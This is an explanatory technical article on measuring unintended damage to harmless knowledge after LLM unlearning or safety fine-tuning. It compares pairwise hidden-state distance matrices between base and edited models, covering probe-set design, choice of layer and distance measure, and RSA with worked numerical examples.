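# Checking pairwise distances between hidden states to detect unintended damage from unlearning or safety fine-tuning

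## What the check compares and why edits cause unintended damage

Developers often edit a language model after its main training has ended. Unlearning removes something the model has learned, such as private data, copyrighted text or knowledge useful for building weapons. Safety fine-tuning trains the model further to refuse dangerous requests and answer delicate ones with care. Either edit can also harm knowledge that the developers meant to keep, which researchers call collateral damage. For example, removing knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous may also remove knowledge of how vaccines work.

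To look for unintended damage, a developer can run a fixed list of harmless inputs through the base model (the model before the edit, even if it had already learned to follow instructions) and the modified model. The developer then measures the distances between the inputs' hidden states within each model and compares the two sets of distances. If the edit left harmless knowledge alone, they should nearly match. No published study appears to have tested the full procedure against separately measured damage in a language model, so the evidence for it comes from work on related measures, image classifiers and other kinds of edit.

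### Hidden states and the distances between them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes information between the tokens and then transforms each token separately. For every token, the layer outputs a hidden state, which is a vector (a list of numbers) that the next layer takes as its input. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) also takes hidden states from the output of each layer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the eight models in that study, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a ten-token prompt produces 320 hidden states. An analyst can average these over the tokens to get one vector per prompt at each layer, as Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues do in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*.

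Take four everyday prompts:

- How long should I boil an egg?
- How do I poach an egg?
- How does a flu vaccine work?
- Why don't antibiotics cure a cold?

A vector of 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, so we can measure the distance between any two such vectors. Because the model uses much the same knowledge for both questions in a pair, we would expect the two egg questions to be close together, the two health questions to be close together, and the two pairs to be far apart.

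There is some evidence that closeness between hidden states is related to a model's behaviour. Using 5,000 nouns, Schiekiera and colleagues had each model pick the two words most related to a cue from 16 candidates. Words that drew similar choices tended to have similar hidden states, and the choices helped predict hidden-state similarity for held-out words. The match was much weaker when the models produced free associations instead. Distance is therefore a rough guide to what a model treats as alike, and its accuracy depends on which behaviour it is compared with.

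### Three ways to make a model forget

An unlearning method starts with a forget set, which is text containing what the model should lose, and a retain set, which is text containing what it should keep. According to *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the ideal result would be a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. That is too expensive for a large model, so practical methods adjust the existing weights, the numbers set during training, to try to produce a similar model.

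Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to text $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}_F$ for an average over the forget set. Ordinary training raises this probability. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_F\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The logarithm has no lower bound, so the loss falls toward minus infinity as the probability approaches zero, and examples the model has already forgotten keep changing the weights as much as before. Zhang and colleagues tried the method by itself on TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 invented authors. The model's general usefulness soon dropped to zero and its output became gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

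Their repair is negative preference optimization (NPO), which measures the model against a frozen copy of the base model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_F\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

Here $\beta$ is a positive setting, and the loss cannot fall below zero. If $r$ is the ratio of the two probabilities, the NPO update is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start $r=1$ and the multiplier is 1, so NPO begins exactly like gradient ascent. With $\beta=1$, once the model gives a text a hundredth of its old probability, the multiplier is about 0.02 and that text barely changes the weights. With either method, developers usually add a term that rewards good predictions on the retain set or penalises departures from the base model's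 predictions there.

Gradient ascent and NPO both act on the model's output. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*, acts on hidden states:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_F\,\lVert h_\theta(x)-c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_R\,\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_{\text{ref}}(x)\rVert^2.$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the hidden state at one chosen layer of the modified model, $h_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the same layer's hidden state in the base model, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ is an average over the retain set. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ is a fixed random direction, $c$ sets the target's distance from the origin, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain set. The first term moves the hidden states of forget inputs toward a meaningless point, so the later layers receive nearly the same random vector for every forget input.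 Huu-Tien and colleagues argue that this makes the model less confident in the next token and causes wrong or nonsensical answers.

The second term in RMU's loss penalises any movement of retain inputs at the chosen layer. The check may therefore find retain-set text undisturbed at that layer even when the model has got worse on neighbouring subjects.

### Safety fine-tuning

Safety fine-tuning has no forget set. In its simplest form, developers pair harmful requests with refusals, add sensitive but legitimate questions with safe answers, and train the model to reproduce those answers. The loss is the ordinary one for supervised fine-tuning, as Chopra (2026) gives it in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*:

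$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\sum_{i}\log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i).$$

Chopra's safety run used 2,000 examples from WildJailbreak, a dataset for training models to refuse harmful requests. Many developers follow this stage with training on preferences between pairs of answers. The training formula does not itself protect the model's handling of harmless questions, such as one about eggs. Any protection comes from including harmless examples in the training data and keeping the changes to the weights small.

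### Why harmless knowledge suffers

A model does not keep a separate set of weights for each subject. A question about flu vaccines and a question about making flu deadlier pass through the same layers and draw on much of the same virology. A little calculus shows what follows. Let $L_f$ and $L_b$ be the ordinary prediction losses on a forget text and on a benign text, and let gradient ascent take a small step of size $\eta$. To a first approximation, the benign loss changes by

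$$\Delta L_b\approx \eta\,\nabla L_b\cdot\nabla L_f,$$

where each gradient $\nabla L$ is the direction in which a change of weights raises that loss fastest. If learning the two texts would move the weights the same way, the product is positive, and forgetting one makes the model worse at the other. If the texts depend on unrelated weights, the product is near zero and the benign text is safe. A retain term pushes back, but only on behalf of text that resembles the retain set.

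Interpretability researchers had long believed that entangled representations worsen collateral damage, but they had no controlled test until *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026). Wybitul and colleagues trained six models, of 254 million parameters each, on English Wikipedia. They set aside a small group of weights for biology in every model and varied the share of training steps, from none to all, in which biology articles could update only that group. Models with more such steps had a greater distance between their hidden states for biology and those for other subjects. All six models were then made to unlearn biology. At the same level of forgetting, the models with the best separation lost about four times less on other subjects than the model with ordinary training, both under RMU and under a weighted form of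 gradient ascent. Under another method, which pushes the weights away from their old values, the advantage was only 1.3-fold and the error bars overlapped. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special training may have altered more than the overlap between subjects, and the models are tiny by current standards. Still, the data and the unlearning methods were the same throughout, which rules out the main alternative explanations of earlier results.

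The damage also typically falls near the forget set. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that retain examples lost more after unlearning when their hidden representations lay closer to the forget set, with loss measured by how much the model's answers departed from its original ones. In experiments by Li and colleagues, RMU cut Zephyr-7B's accuracy on biosecurity questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Average accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but accuracy dropped sharply on introductory virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects nearest to the forget set.

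### The check in five steps

1. Fix a list of benign inputs, the probe set, and use exactly the same text for both models.
2. Run every input through the base model and the modified model, and save the hidden states at the same layers and token positions.
3. At each layer, compute the distance between every pair of inputs inside the base model, then do the same inside the modified model. The result is two distance matrices per layer.
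4. Compare the two matrices. Common scores are the correlation between their entries, the related measure CKA (centered kernel alignment), and the share of each input's nearest neighbours that stay the same.
5. Judge whether the difference is larger than harmless variation would produce.

With the four prompts above there are six pairs, and with a hundred prompts there would be 4,950. The following numbers are invented, to show what a developer might see at one layer after removing dangerous virology:

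| Pair of questions | Distance in base model | Distance in modified model |
|---|---|---|
| Boil an egg / poach an egg | 2 | 2 |
| Flu vaccine / antibiotics and colds | 3 | 7 |
| Boil an egg / flu vaccine | 9 | 9 |
| Boil an egg / antibiotics and colds | 8 | 8 |
| Poach an egg / flu vaccine | 9 | 9 |
| Poach an egg / antibiotics and colds | 8 | 8 |

Five of the six distances have stayed the same, but the two health questions are now farther apart. A developer who saw this would read the modified model's answers about vaccines and colds. The pattern of distances in such a matrix is called its pairwise structure, and it shows what the model treats as similar and what it treats as different. Much of the literature instead uses the term representational geometry, which *Picking BERT's Brain* (2020) defines as the spatial arrangement of a set of vectors.

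### Pairwise structure and same-input drift

It would be simpler to skip the matrices and ask how far each hidden state has moved between the two models. That quantity is same-input drift, and it can give a quite different answer. Let $h_i$ be the hidden state of input $i$ in the base model and $h_i+\delta_i$ its hidden state in the modified model. Drift is the length of $\delta_i$. The gap between inputs $i$ and $j$, on the other hand, becomes

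$$h'_i-h'_j=(h_i-h_j)+(\delta_i-\delta_j),$$

so only the difference between the two movements counts. If the edit shifts every input by the same vector, drift can be enormous while every distance stays exactly as it was. Rotating the whole space likewise moves the points and preserves the distances. Conversely, two close neighbours can each move a little, in opposite directions, and stop being neighbours. (A common shift is not automatically harmless, since later layers read the coordinates themselves. That is one reason to look at several layers.)

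Chopra's measurements show that drift can look reassuringly small. After the safety run on Gemma 3 1B, the layer 22 hidden states of held-out examples had an average cosine similarity of 0.980 with those from before the run, where 1 means the same direction. But a cosine of 0.98 is an angle of about 11 degrees, and two different prompts may have been no further apart than that before the run, because hidden states occupy a narrow cone, as Schiekiera and colleagues note. Chopra also passed the hidden states through a sparse autoencoder, which breaks them down into more interpretable features, and the similarity fell to 0.707. Part of that drop may come from the autoencoder, which had learned its features from the base model. Both figures compare each input with itself before and after the run, so neither measures pairwise structure.

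Distance matrices also let us compare networks whose hidden states have no common coordinates, which is why they exist. The seventeenth number in one network's hidden state has no fixed counterpart in another's, and the two hidden states may differ in length. The matrices are still comparable because their rows and columns stand for the same inputs, so the entry for the two egg questions means the same thing in both. A base model and its modified version are easier to compare because they share a layout and a starting point, so one can subtract their vectors. But the edit may change what a coordinate means, and the matrices do not depend on coordinates keeping their meanings.

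Neuroscientists first faced a harder version of this problem when they wanted to test computer models of vision against brain recordings but could not tell which unit of the model corresponded to which spot in the scan. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed comparing tables of dissimilarities between stimuli instead of the activity patterns themselves. The method's abbreviation, RSA, now refers to the correlation between two such tables.

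Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, used RSA to compare a language model before and after further training. They fine-tuned BERT, which has 12 layers, separately on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering questions about a passage, and parsing grammar. For each fine-tuned version, they built a similarity matrix over 5,000 tokens at every layer and correlated it with the matrix from the original BERT. The layers nearest the input hardly changed. For sentence inference, the correlation was still 0.84 at the second-to-last layer, whereas grammar parsing changed the model from layer 4 or 5 upward. The inference and question-answering models changed much more on text from their own task than on Wikipedia sentences, the closest thing in that study to benign inputs. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025),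 in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, used the same idea to compare a model's word vectors during training with those of the finished model. These studies show that the method works as a before-and-after comparison, but neither looked at unlearning or safety training.

### What the check adds to benchmark accuracy

A benchmark needs questions with agreed answers, and it can detect damage only in the areas its questions cover. MMLU revealed the loss of virology knowledge after RMU because it happens to have a virology section. *PreUnlearn* (2026) cites work by Ko and colleagues in which fixed benchmarks, including MMLU, missed collateral damage from unlearning. The distance check needs no answer key, so its probe set can include recipes, letters of condolence or anything else that people send to the model.

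A drop in accuracy can also overstate the damage. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) report in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* that small changes to the weights near the output can sharply lower a model's scores while leaving its internal features intact. In some of their experiments, performance collapsed on all tasks, and brief further training restored it. A developer who sees only the scores cannot tell this kind of temporary collapse from a lasting loss.

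The comparison gives a result for every layer, so it can also show where in the model a change begins. Merchant and colleagues used RSA to find that most of the change from fine-tuning was in the last two layers, and a separate experiment supported this. When they froze the lower layers during fine-tuning, performance on sentence inference held up until they froze the last two layers as well. RMU can be used to test the measurement itself. It updates the weights of only three consecutive layers, so hidden states below the first of the three cannot change, and the two distance matrices there must agree up to rounding error. If they disagree, there is a bug in the code that extracts the hidden states.

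## Choosing the inputs and measuring distances inside each model

The check can detect damage only to knowledge that at least one probe input draws on. For example, a hundred cooking questions will not show that a model has lost its knowledge of vaccines. The inputs should therefore cover the areas where researchers have found damage, and the hidden states and distance function should keep that damage visible.

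### A probe set in bands

A developer can sort candidate inputs into three bands by how closely they relate to the subject of the edit. For safety fine-tuning, the subject is the kind of request the model has learned to refuse.

| Band | After unlearning dangerous virology | After safety fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Near | How does a flu vaccine work? | Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix? |
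| Same domain | How does the liver break down alcohol? | How does bleach remove a stain? |
| Distant | How do I poach an egg? | How do I poach an egg? |

Every input in the table is benign, but the near band should also contain some harmless prompts that use the forget set's terms. Measuring a few prompts from the forget set alongside the benign inputs can test whether the method detects the edit. If even their distances do not change, the chosen layer or distance function may be insensitive to this edit.

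*PreUnlearn* measured damage in bands much like these, using perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. It sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each. It applied gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, which trains the model on an adjusted version of its own predictions, to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, unlearning each of the 100 forget sets separately. In all six combinations of model and method, average perplexity rose most on the forget set, less on other passages about the same subject, and least on the other nine subjects. Gradient ascent on Llama multiplied average perplexity by 5.2, 3.8 and 2.4 respectively. NPO and UNDIAL raised it far less, by 5% to 65% on the forget set.

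Perplexity can rise a good deal with only a small drop in accuracy. After gradient ascent, Llama's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same passages fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same subject and 2.9 on other subjects. The order is the same as for perplexity, but accuracy fell only slightly more on the same subject than on others. A developer therefore can't assume that the distant band is undamaged and use it as a control. Some subjects were also more vulnerable than others, so the distant band should cover several.

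*PreUnlearn* also tried to predict the damage before any unlearning took place. For each pairing of a forget set with an evaluation set, it predicted the rise in log perplexity on the evaluation set divided by the rise on the forget set. It used 80 features of the texts, such as their length and the distance between the two sets' average positions in a small, separate sentence encoder. That distance was the strongest predictor, and evaluation sets farther from the forget set suffered less damage. On a subject that the predictor had never seen, the best version explained between 58% and 89% of the variance, depending on the model and method. The ranking results are less clear, because the text reports a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL across both models, while a table reports 0.59 for Llama under what appears to be the same protocol. Either would be good enough to help a developer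 decide where to put extra probes. An off-the-shelf encoder can therefore be used to sort texts into initial bands with little compute, though it measures similarity between texts and not between the edited model's hidden states.

### Damage close to the forget set

The clearest evidence of local damage comes from image classifiers. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) made classifiers unlearn half the couch pictures in CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes. They compared each unlearned classifier with one trained from scratch without those pictures. This comparison matters because some loss of accuracy is legitimate. Even the classifier trained from scratch recognised only 49.6% of couches in the test set.

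Influence unlearning, which estimates how the weights would differ if training had left out the deleted examples, did well on average but poorly on the retained couches. Over four standard measures, it came within 6.6 points of the retrained classifier, second best of seven methods. Its accuracy was 99.6% on all retained pictures, against 99.9% after retraining, but only 74.6% on the retained couches, against 99.7%. Those couches make up about one in 200 of the retained pictures, so misclassifying another quarter of them lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.13 points.

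Dolgova and Stich also worked out why the damage is local in a simple case. Take a linear regression and apply gradient ascent to one deleted example $x_f$. To leading order, the extra squared error on a retained example $x_q$ is

$$\text{extra error}\;\propto\;\langle x_q,x_f\rangle^2,$$

so an example half as aligned with the deleted one suffers a quarter of the damage. A second result, for logistic regression, has a direct bearing on probe sets. If unlearning assigns random labels to the forget set while training on the whole retain set, it can end up matching the retrained model on every retained example and still be wrong about new examples near the forget set. A near band taken from the retain set could miss exactly this damage. The probes should be inputs that the unlearning procedure never trained on.

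There is weaker evidence of the same pattern in language models. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) introduces a benchmark built from facts in Wikidata, a public database of linked facts. For example, a model might have to forget that Einstein won the Nobel Prize but remember where he was born. After unlearning, the average probability of the correct answer was 0.85 for the quarter of retained questions least similar to the forget questions (average cosine similarity 0.48) and 0.75 for the most similar quarter (0.61). Dahal and colleagues call this difference in answer probability collateral drift, but it is not the same-input drift of hidden states. They don't report the two groups' probabilities before unlearning, so part of the gap may have already existed.

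*GONE* selects retained facts that are more than three links away from the forgotten answer in the database, yet their average similarity to the forget questions was 0.55. Facts that are far apart in a database can therefore be fairly close inside a model, so after sorting probes by subject, it is worth measuring each one's similarity to the forget set in the base model and moving any that are in the wrong band. Using only the base model keeps the edit from influencing the sorting.

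### How a global average hides local damage

Suppose a probe set has 500 inputs: 100 near, 100 from the same domain and 100 from each of three distant subjects. That makes $500\times499/2=124{,}750$ pairs. If an edit damages 20 of the near inputs, the pairs that involve at least one of them number

$$124{,}750-\frac{480\times479}{2}=9{,}790,$$

or about 8%. Now take an extreme case, in which those distances turn into random numbers with the same average and spread as before, while all the others stay exactly as they were. The expected correlation between the two matrices is then roughly one minus the affected share.

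| What the score covers | Share of distances affected | Approximate correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 inputs | 8% | 0.92 |
| The near band only | 36% | 0.64 |
| One undamaged input's distances to the other 499 | 4% | 0.96 |
| One damaged input's distances to the other 499 | 100% | 0 |

The global score is still 0.92, even though the distances from twenty inputs to the rest bear no relation to those in the original model. A developer who saw the near band's score would look more closely, and could use the scores for single inputs to find which prompts to read. Developers should therefore report a score for each band and each input, with the global score as background. Bands of equal size are easier to compare, since some scores are biased in small samples.

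The problem also arises when the damage is widespread but local. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, simulated 20 points in five groups, kept the centres of the groups in place and shuffled the points within each group. The correlation was 0.93 over all distances but −0.16 when restricted to nearest neighbours. They also compared 16 language models with one another on web text and found an average correlation of about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but only about 0.10 within the smallest neighbourhoods.

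Scores within a band can miss damage too, if the whole band moves together. The derivation in *GONE* shows how this can happen. Let $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$ be the movements of two hidden states $h_i$ and $h_j$ after a small change of weights $\Delta\theta$, and let $L$ limit how fast the effect of that change varies from one hidden state to another. To a first approximation,

$$\lVert\delta_i-\delta_j\rVert\le L\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert.$$

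Dahal and colleagues use this to argue that unlearning one fact must also move its close neighbours. It also follows that close neighbours move in nearly the same way, so the distance between them changes by at most a small fraction when $L\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert$ is small. Three questions about vaccines could all move a long way and stay nearly the same distance from one another, but their distances from the cooking questions would be more likely to change. With the 500 inputs above, the near band has 40,000 distances to inputs in other bands, and these need a separate score.

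### Which token, which layer

To get one vector per prompt at each layer, developers usually take either the hidden state of the last token or the average over all tokens. In models that generate text from left to right, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's state can reflect the whole prompt. The model also predicts the first word of its answer from this state, so it is a natural place to look for changes in refusal. But it may reflect the coming word more than the prompt's subject. The average gives every part of the prompt some weight, but it can dilute a change that affects a single word.

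*Meaning Contracts* (Godoy Ortiz, 2026) used both the sentence average and the last token in four models. As phrases became more specific, for example from "report" to "environmental audit report", the sentence averages for different wordings moved closer together. The last token showed a sharper difference in the shape of the resulting cluster. Both come from the same run of the model, so there is little reason to save only one.

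No single layer is best either. Layer 0 contains the token vectors before any processing, and Schiekiera and colleagues leave it out because it reflects the identity of words more than their meaning in context. Wu and Khosla found that in the first layer, sentences with their words in random order matched the originals better than paraphrases did, but deeper in the network the paraphrases matched better. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) found that in Pythia 6.9B, the part of the hidden states associated with meaning builds up in the central layers during training. *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) describes a transition from layers that process the context to later ones that form the prediction.

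The middle layers are therefore a reasonable place to look for lost knowledge, and the late layers for changes in how the model answers. Saving one vector per prompt from every layer takes only about 260 megabytes for 500 prompts and a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B. Among 32 layers, one will probably look alarming and another reassuring by chance, so the developer should choose the main layers before seeing the modified model's results and report the others as well.

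### The chat template

Chat models receive a user's question inside a template, which adds markers for whose turn it is and often some standing instructions. Both models need the same template, token for token, or the comparison will mix the effect of the template with that of the edit. If safety fine-tuning introduced a new template, researchers can run both models with the old one and then both with the new one. A change that appears under only one template may have more to do with format than with knowledge.

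The template can also distort the average over tokens. Suppose that it puts 30 tokens before the question, with average hidden state $c$, and that the question has $n$ tokens with average $p$. The average over everything is

$$\bar h=\frac{30\,c+n\,p}{30+n}.$$

Since the template tokens come first, $c$ is the same for every question. It makes up three quarters of the average for a 10-token question but half for a 30-token one, so two questions with the same $p$ but different lengths would have different averages. Averaging over only the question's own tokens avoids this. If the last token is used instead, the template can help. When it ends in a marker that opens the model's turn, every prompt ends in the same token, and differences between the questions' final words or punctuation marks matter less.

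### Euclidean, cosine and correlation distance

The three common distances between hidden states $h_i$ and $h_j$ are

$$d_{\text{Euc}}=\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert,\qquad d_{\cos}=1-\frac{h_i\cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i\rVert\,\lVert h_j\rVert},\qquad d_{\text{corr}}=1-r(h_i,h_j),$$

where $r$ is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of numbers. Euclidean distance depends on both the directions and the lengths of the vectors. Cosine distance depends only on their directions. Correlation distance is cosine distance after subtracting from each vector the average of its own numbers.

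*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) argues for measuring angles, on the grounds that direction carries the meaning while length reflects how strongly a concept is present. Hidden states also grow longer with depth, because each layer adds its output to what came before. *Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States* (ICML 2026) shows that this generally made Euclidean distances grow from layer to layer, whether the prompts were meaningful, unrelated to one another or strings of random tokens. Differences between topics became visible only with cosine distance after centring, which subtracts the average hidden state of all the inputs from each hidden state.

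The check compares the two models at the same layer, so the growth in hidden-state length with depth largely cancels out. But an input with an unusually long hidden state still has a large Euclidean distance from all the others, whatever its content. RMU pushes the hidden states of forget inputs toward a target of fixed length, and this may also lengthen or shorten those of nearby benign inputs. Cosine distance would miss a pure change of length. Such a change is often less serious than a change of direction, because later layers in most current models rescale a hidden state before using it, but it does alter how much those layers' additions count. It is probably best to use centred cosine distance for the main comparison and report each input's vector length in both models beside it.

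Why centre at all? Hidden states often share a large common part. If every vector is a common vector $m$ plus an individual part of length 1, and the individual parts are at right angles to $m$ and to one another, the cosine similarity of any two is

$$\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\lVert m\rVert^2+1}.$$

With $\lVert m\rVert=2$ this is 0.8, although the individual parts have nothing in common. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports average similarities between different prompts of about 0.8 in a Pythia model and about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral models. The 0.55 in *GONE* is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how similar unrelated prompts are in that model.

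An edit can also change $m$. If safety fine-tuning adds the same vector to every hidden state, Euclidean distances don't change but uncentred cosine distances do. Centring each model on its own average removes this effect. However, the average depends on the probe set, so damage to a large band will shift it and slightly change the other bands' distances. Giving each band equal weight in the average limits this. Correlation distance can't replace centring, because it subtracts the average of each vector's own components rather than the average over the inputs. Wu and Khosla use both centring and correlation distance.

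### Dimensions that dominate a distance

Some of the numbers in a hidden state can be far larger than the rest. Researchers call such coordinates rogue dimensions, and extremely large single values massive activations. If two hidden states of 4,096 numbers differ by 100 in one coordinate and by 1 in each of the others, their squared Euclidean distance is $4{,}095+10{,}000$, and the one coordinate contributes 71% of it. A slight change in that coordinate would look like a large change in the model, while serious damage spread over the other 4,095 might barely change the distance.

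The remedy depends on whether the large coordinate varies. If it is near 1,000 for every input, it adds almost nothing to Euclidean distance but pushes every uncentred cosine similarity close to 1, and centring solves the problem. If it varies widely between inputs, centring is not enough. One can then standardize, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation over the probe set. The standard deviations should come from the base model and apply to both models. If each model used its own, a coordinate whose spread had doubled would look unchanged. Standardizing has a cost, since it also magnifies coordinates that hardly vary and may contain mostly noise. (Massive activations often occur at the first token, so leaving that token out of an average is a sensible precaution.)

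Sometimes the dominant variation lies along a direction that mixes many coordinates. Godoy Ortiz tested 1,200 sentences in English, German, Spanish, Arabic and Chinese. In the raw hidden states, a few directions that mostly encoded properties such as the sentence's language obscured its meaning. Godoy Ortiz removed up to ten directions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. Over a range of layers in all four models, sentences with the same meaning were then closest together, sentences with different meanings from the same domain were farther apart, and sentences from different domains were farthest apart.

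This kind of cleaning could erase the damage the check is meant to detect. If an edit pushes half the near band along a new direction, that direction may become one of those with the most variation in the modified model, and removing each model's top directions separately would delete it. It is safer to take the directions from the base model and remove the same ones from both models, and to also report the results without the removal.

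Mahalanobis distance goes further by rescaling every direction according to its variance. Godoy Ortiz computes it from only the 128 or 256 strongest directions, because estimates for the weaker ones are unreliable even with 1,200 sentences. The rescaling shrinks the directions that separate concepts and stretches those that separate wordings, so two freely worded sentences about the same idea can be farther apart than sentences about different ideas. Mahalanobis distance is therefore a poor first choice for finding lost knowledge.

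### Length, wording and format

Both models receive the same text, so a difference in length or format between two prompts affects both distance matrices and makes them more alike. If half the probes are one-line questions and the other half are long lists, both models will probably separate the two groups, and the score will be high even if distances based on meaning have changed. If the near band has longer prompts than the distant band, a difference between their scores may come from length.

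Godoy Ortiz kept the number of tokens nearly constant in the experiments on specific and general phrases, even though this made some sentences awkward. For a probe set, it should be enough to give every band the same mix of lengths and formats. The type of prompt needs the same care, because a result from one type may not carry over to another. Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, compared 23 pairs of models before and after instruction tuning, using 50 prompts of each of four types. The change measured by RSA was 2.37 times the change measured by CKA for factual prompts, but only 1.44 times for instructions.

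That leaves the question of whether a high score reflects meaning or just shared words, which Wu and Khosla's counterfactual RSA can help answer. Ordinary RSA gives models A and B the same sentences, whereas the counterfactual version alters one sentence of each pair in model B. If $f_B(x)$ is model B's hidden state for sentence $x$, and $g$ is an alteration such as scrambling the words, the new distances are

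$$D^{B,g}_{ij}=d\big(f_B(x_i),\,f_B(g(x_j))\big),\qquad i\ne j.$$

The score is the rank correlation between these distances and model A's distances for the original sentences. If this score is well below the ordinary score, the agreement depended on something the alteration destroyed.

| Alteration | Ordinary score | Score after alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Words in random order | 0.47 | 0.22 |
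| Content words only, shuffled | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Negation added or removed | 0.43 | 0.18 |

The agreement largely held when the text was reworded and depended heavily on word order, so shared vocabulary cannot explain all of it. But changing the clause structure, the order of sentences, or who did what to whom made almost no difference. For example, "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president" were practically interchangeable.

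Wu and Khosla compared different models, but their method is easy to adapt to comparing one model before and after an edit. Without looking at the modified model, a developer can first put the base model in both roles and choose the layers and distance functions for which paraphrasing lowers the score only a little and scrambling lowers it a lot. If paraphrasing lowers the score much more once the modified model is in role B, that would suggest the edit made the model more sensitive to wording. The score barely changes under role reversals, so the developer can include both versions of a sentence in the probe set as separate inputs and check whether the distance between them has shrunk.

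## Comparing the two distance matrices

At each layer, the developer now has two distance matrices that list the same inputs in the same order. The next step is to reduce them to one or two numbers, but there is no agreed way to do this. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) cites a survey of over thirty measures of similarity between neural representations, many of which give different numbers for the same data. The measures differ mainly in which changes they don't detect. For example, many scores stay the same when an edit rotates all the hidden states together. That is convenient if the rotation does no harm, but the developer needs to know which other changes a score doesn't detect.

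### Four prompts and four edits

Suppose that hidden states had only two numbers, so that we could draw them on paper:

| | Prompt | Hidden state in base model |
|---|---|---|
| a | How long should I boil an egg? | (0, 0) |
| b | How do I poach an egg? | (0, 3) |
| c | How does bleach remove a stain? | (4, 0) |
| d | Why does baking soda fizz in vinegar? | (4, 3) |

The prompts are the corners of a rectangle, with cooking on the left and chemistry on the right. Now imagine four different edits:

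- Halving shrinks the whole figure to half its size.
- Mirroring flips it top to bottom. Every prompt moves 3 units, but no distance changes.
- The collapse moves d onto c, as if the model could no longer tell the two chemistry questions apart.
- The swap makes c and d trade places.

| Pair | Base model | Halving | Mirroring | Collapse | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
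| c, d | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| a, c | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| b, d | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| a, d | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| b, c | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

These are Euclidean distances, which are the easiest to draw.

### RSA

RSA takes one column of distances from each model and correlates them. If $d_p$ and $d'_p$ are the distances for pair $p$ in the base and modified models, and $\bar d$ and $\bar d'$ are their averages, the Pearson version is

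$$\text{RSA}=\frac{\sum_p (d_p-\bar d)(d'_p-\bar d')}{\sqrt{\sum_p (d_p-\bar d)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_p (d'_p-\bar d')^2}}.$$

Take the collapse. The average distance is 4 before the edit and 3.5 after it. In the order of the table, the differences from the average are

$$\text{before: } -1,\,-1,\,0,\,0,\,1,\,1\qquad \text{after: } -0.5,\,-3.5,\,0.5,\,1.5,\,0.5,\,1.5.$$

Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding gives $0.5+3.5+0+0+0.5+1.5=6$. The squares add up to 4 and 17.5, so

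$$\text{RSA}=\frac{6}{\sqrt{4\times17.5}}\approx0.72.$$

The same calculation gives 0.50 for the swap and 1.00 for both halving and mirroring. Pearson RSA can't detect halving because a correlation stays the same when every distance grows or shrinks by the same factor. It also stays the same when every distance grows by the same amount.

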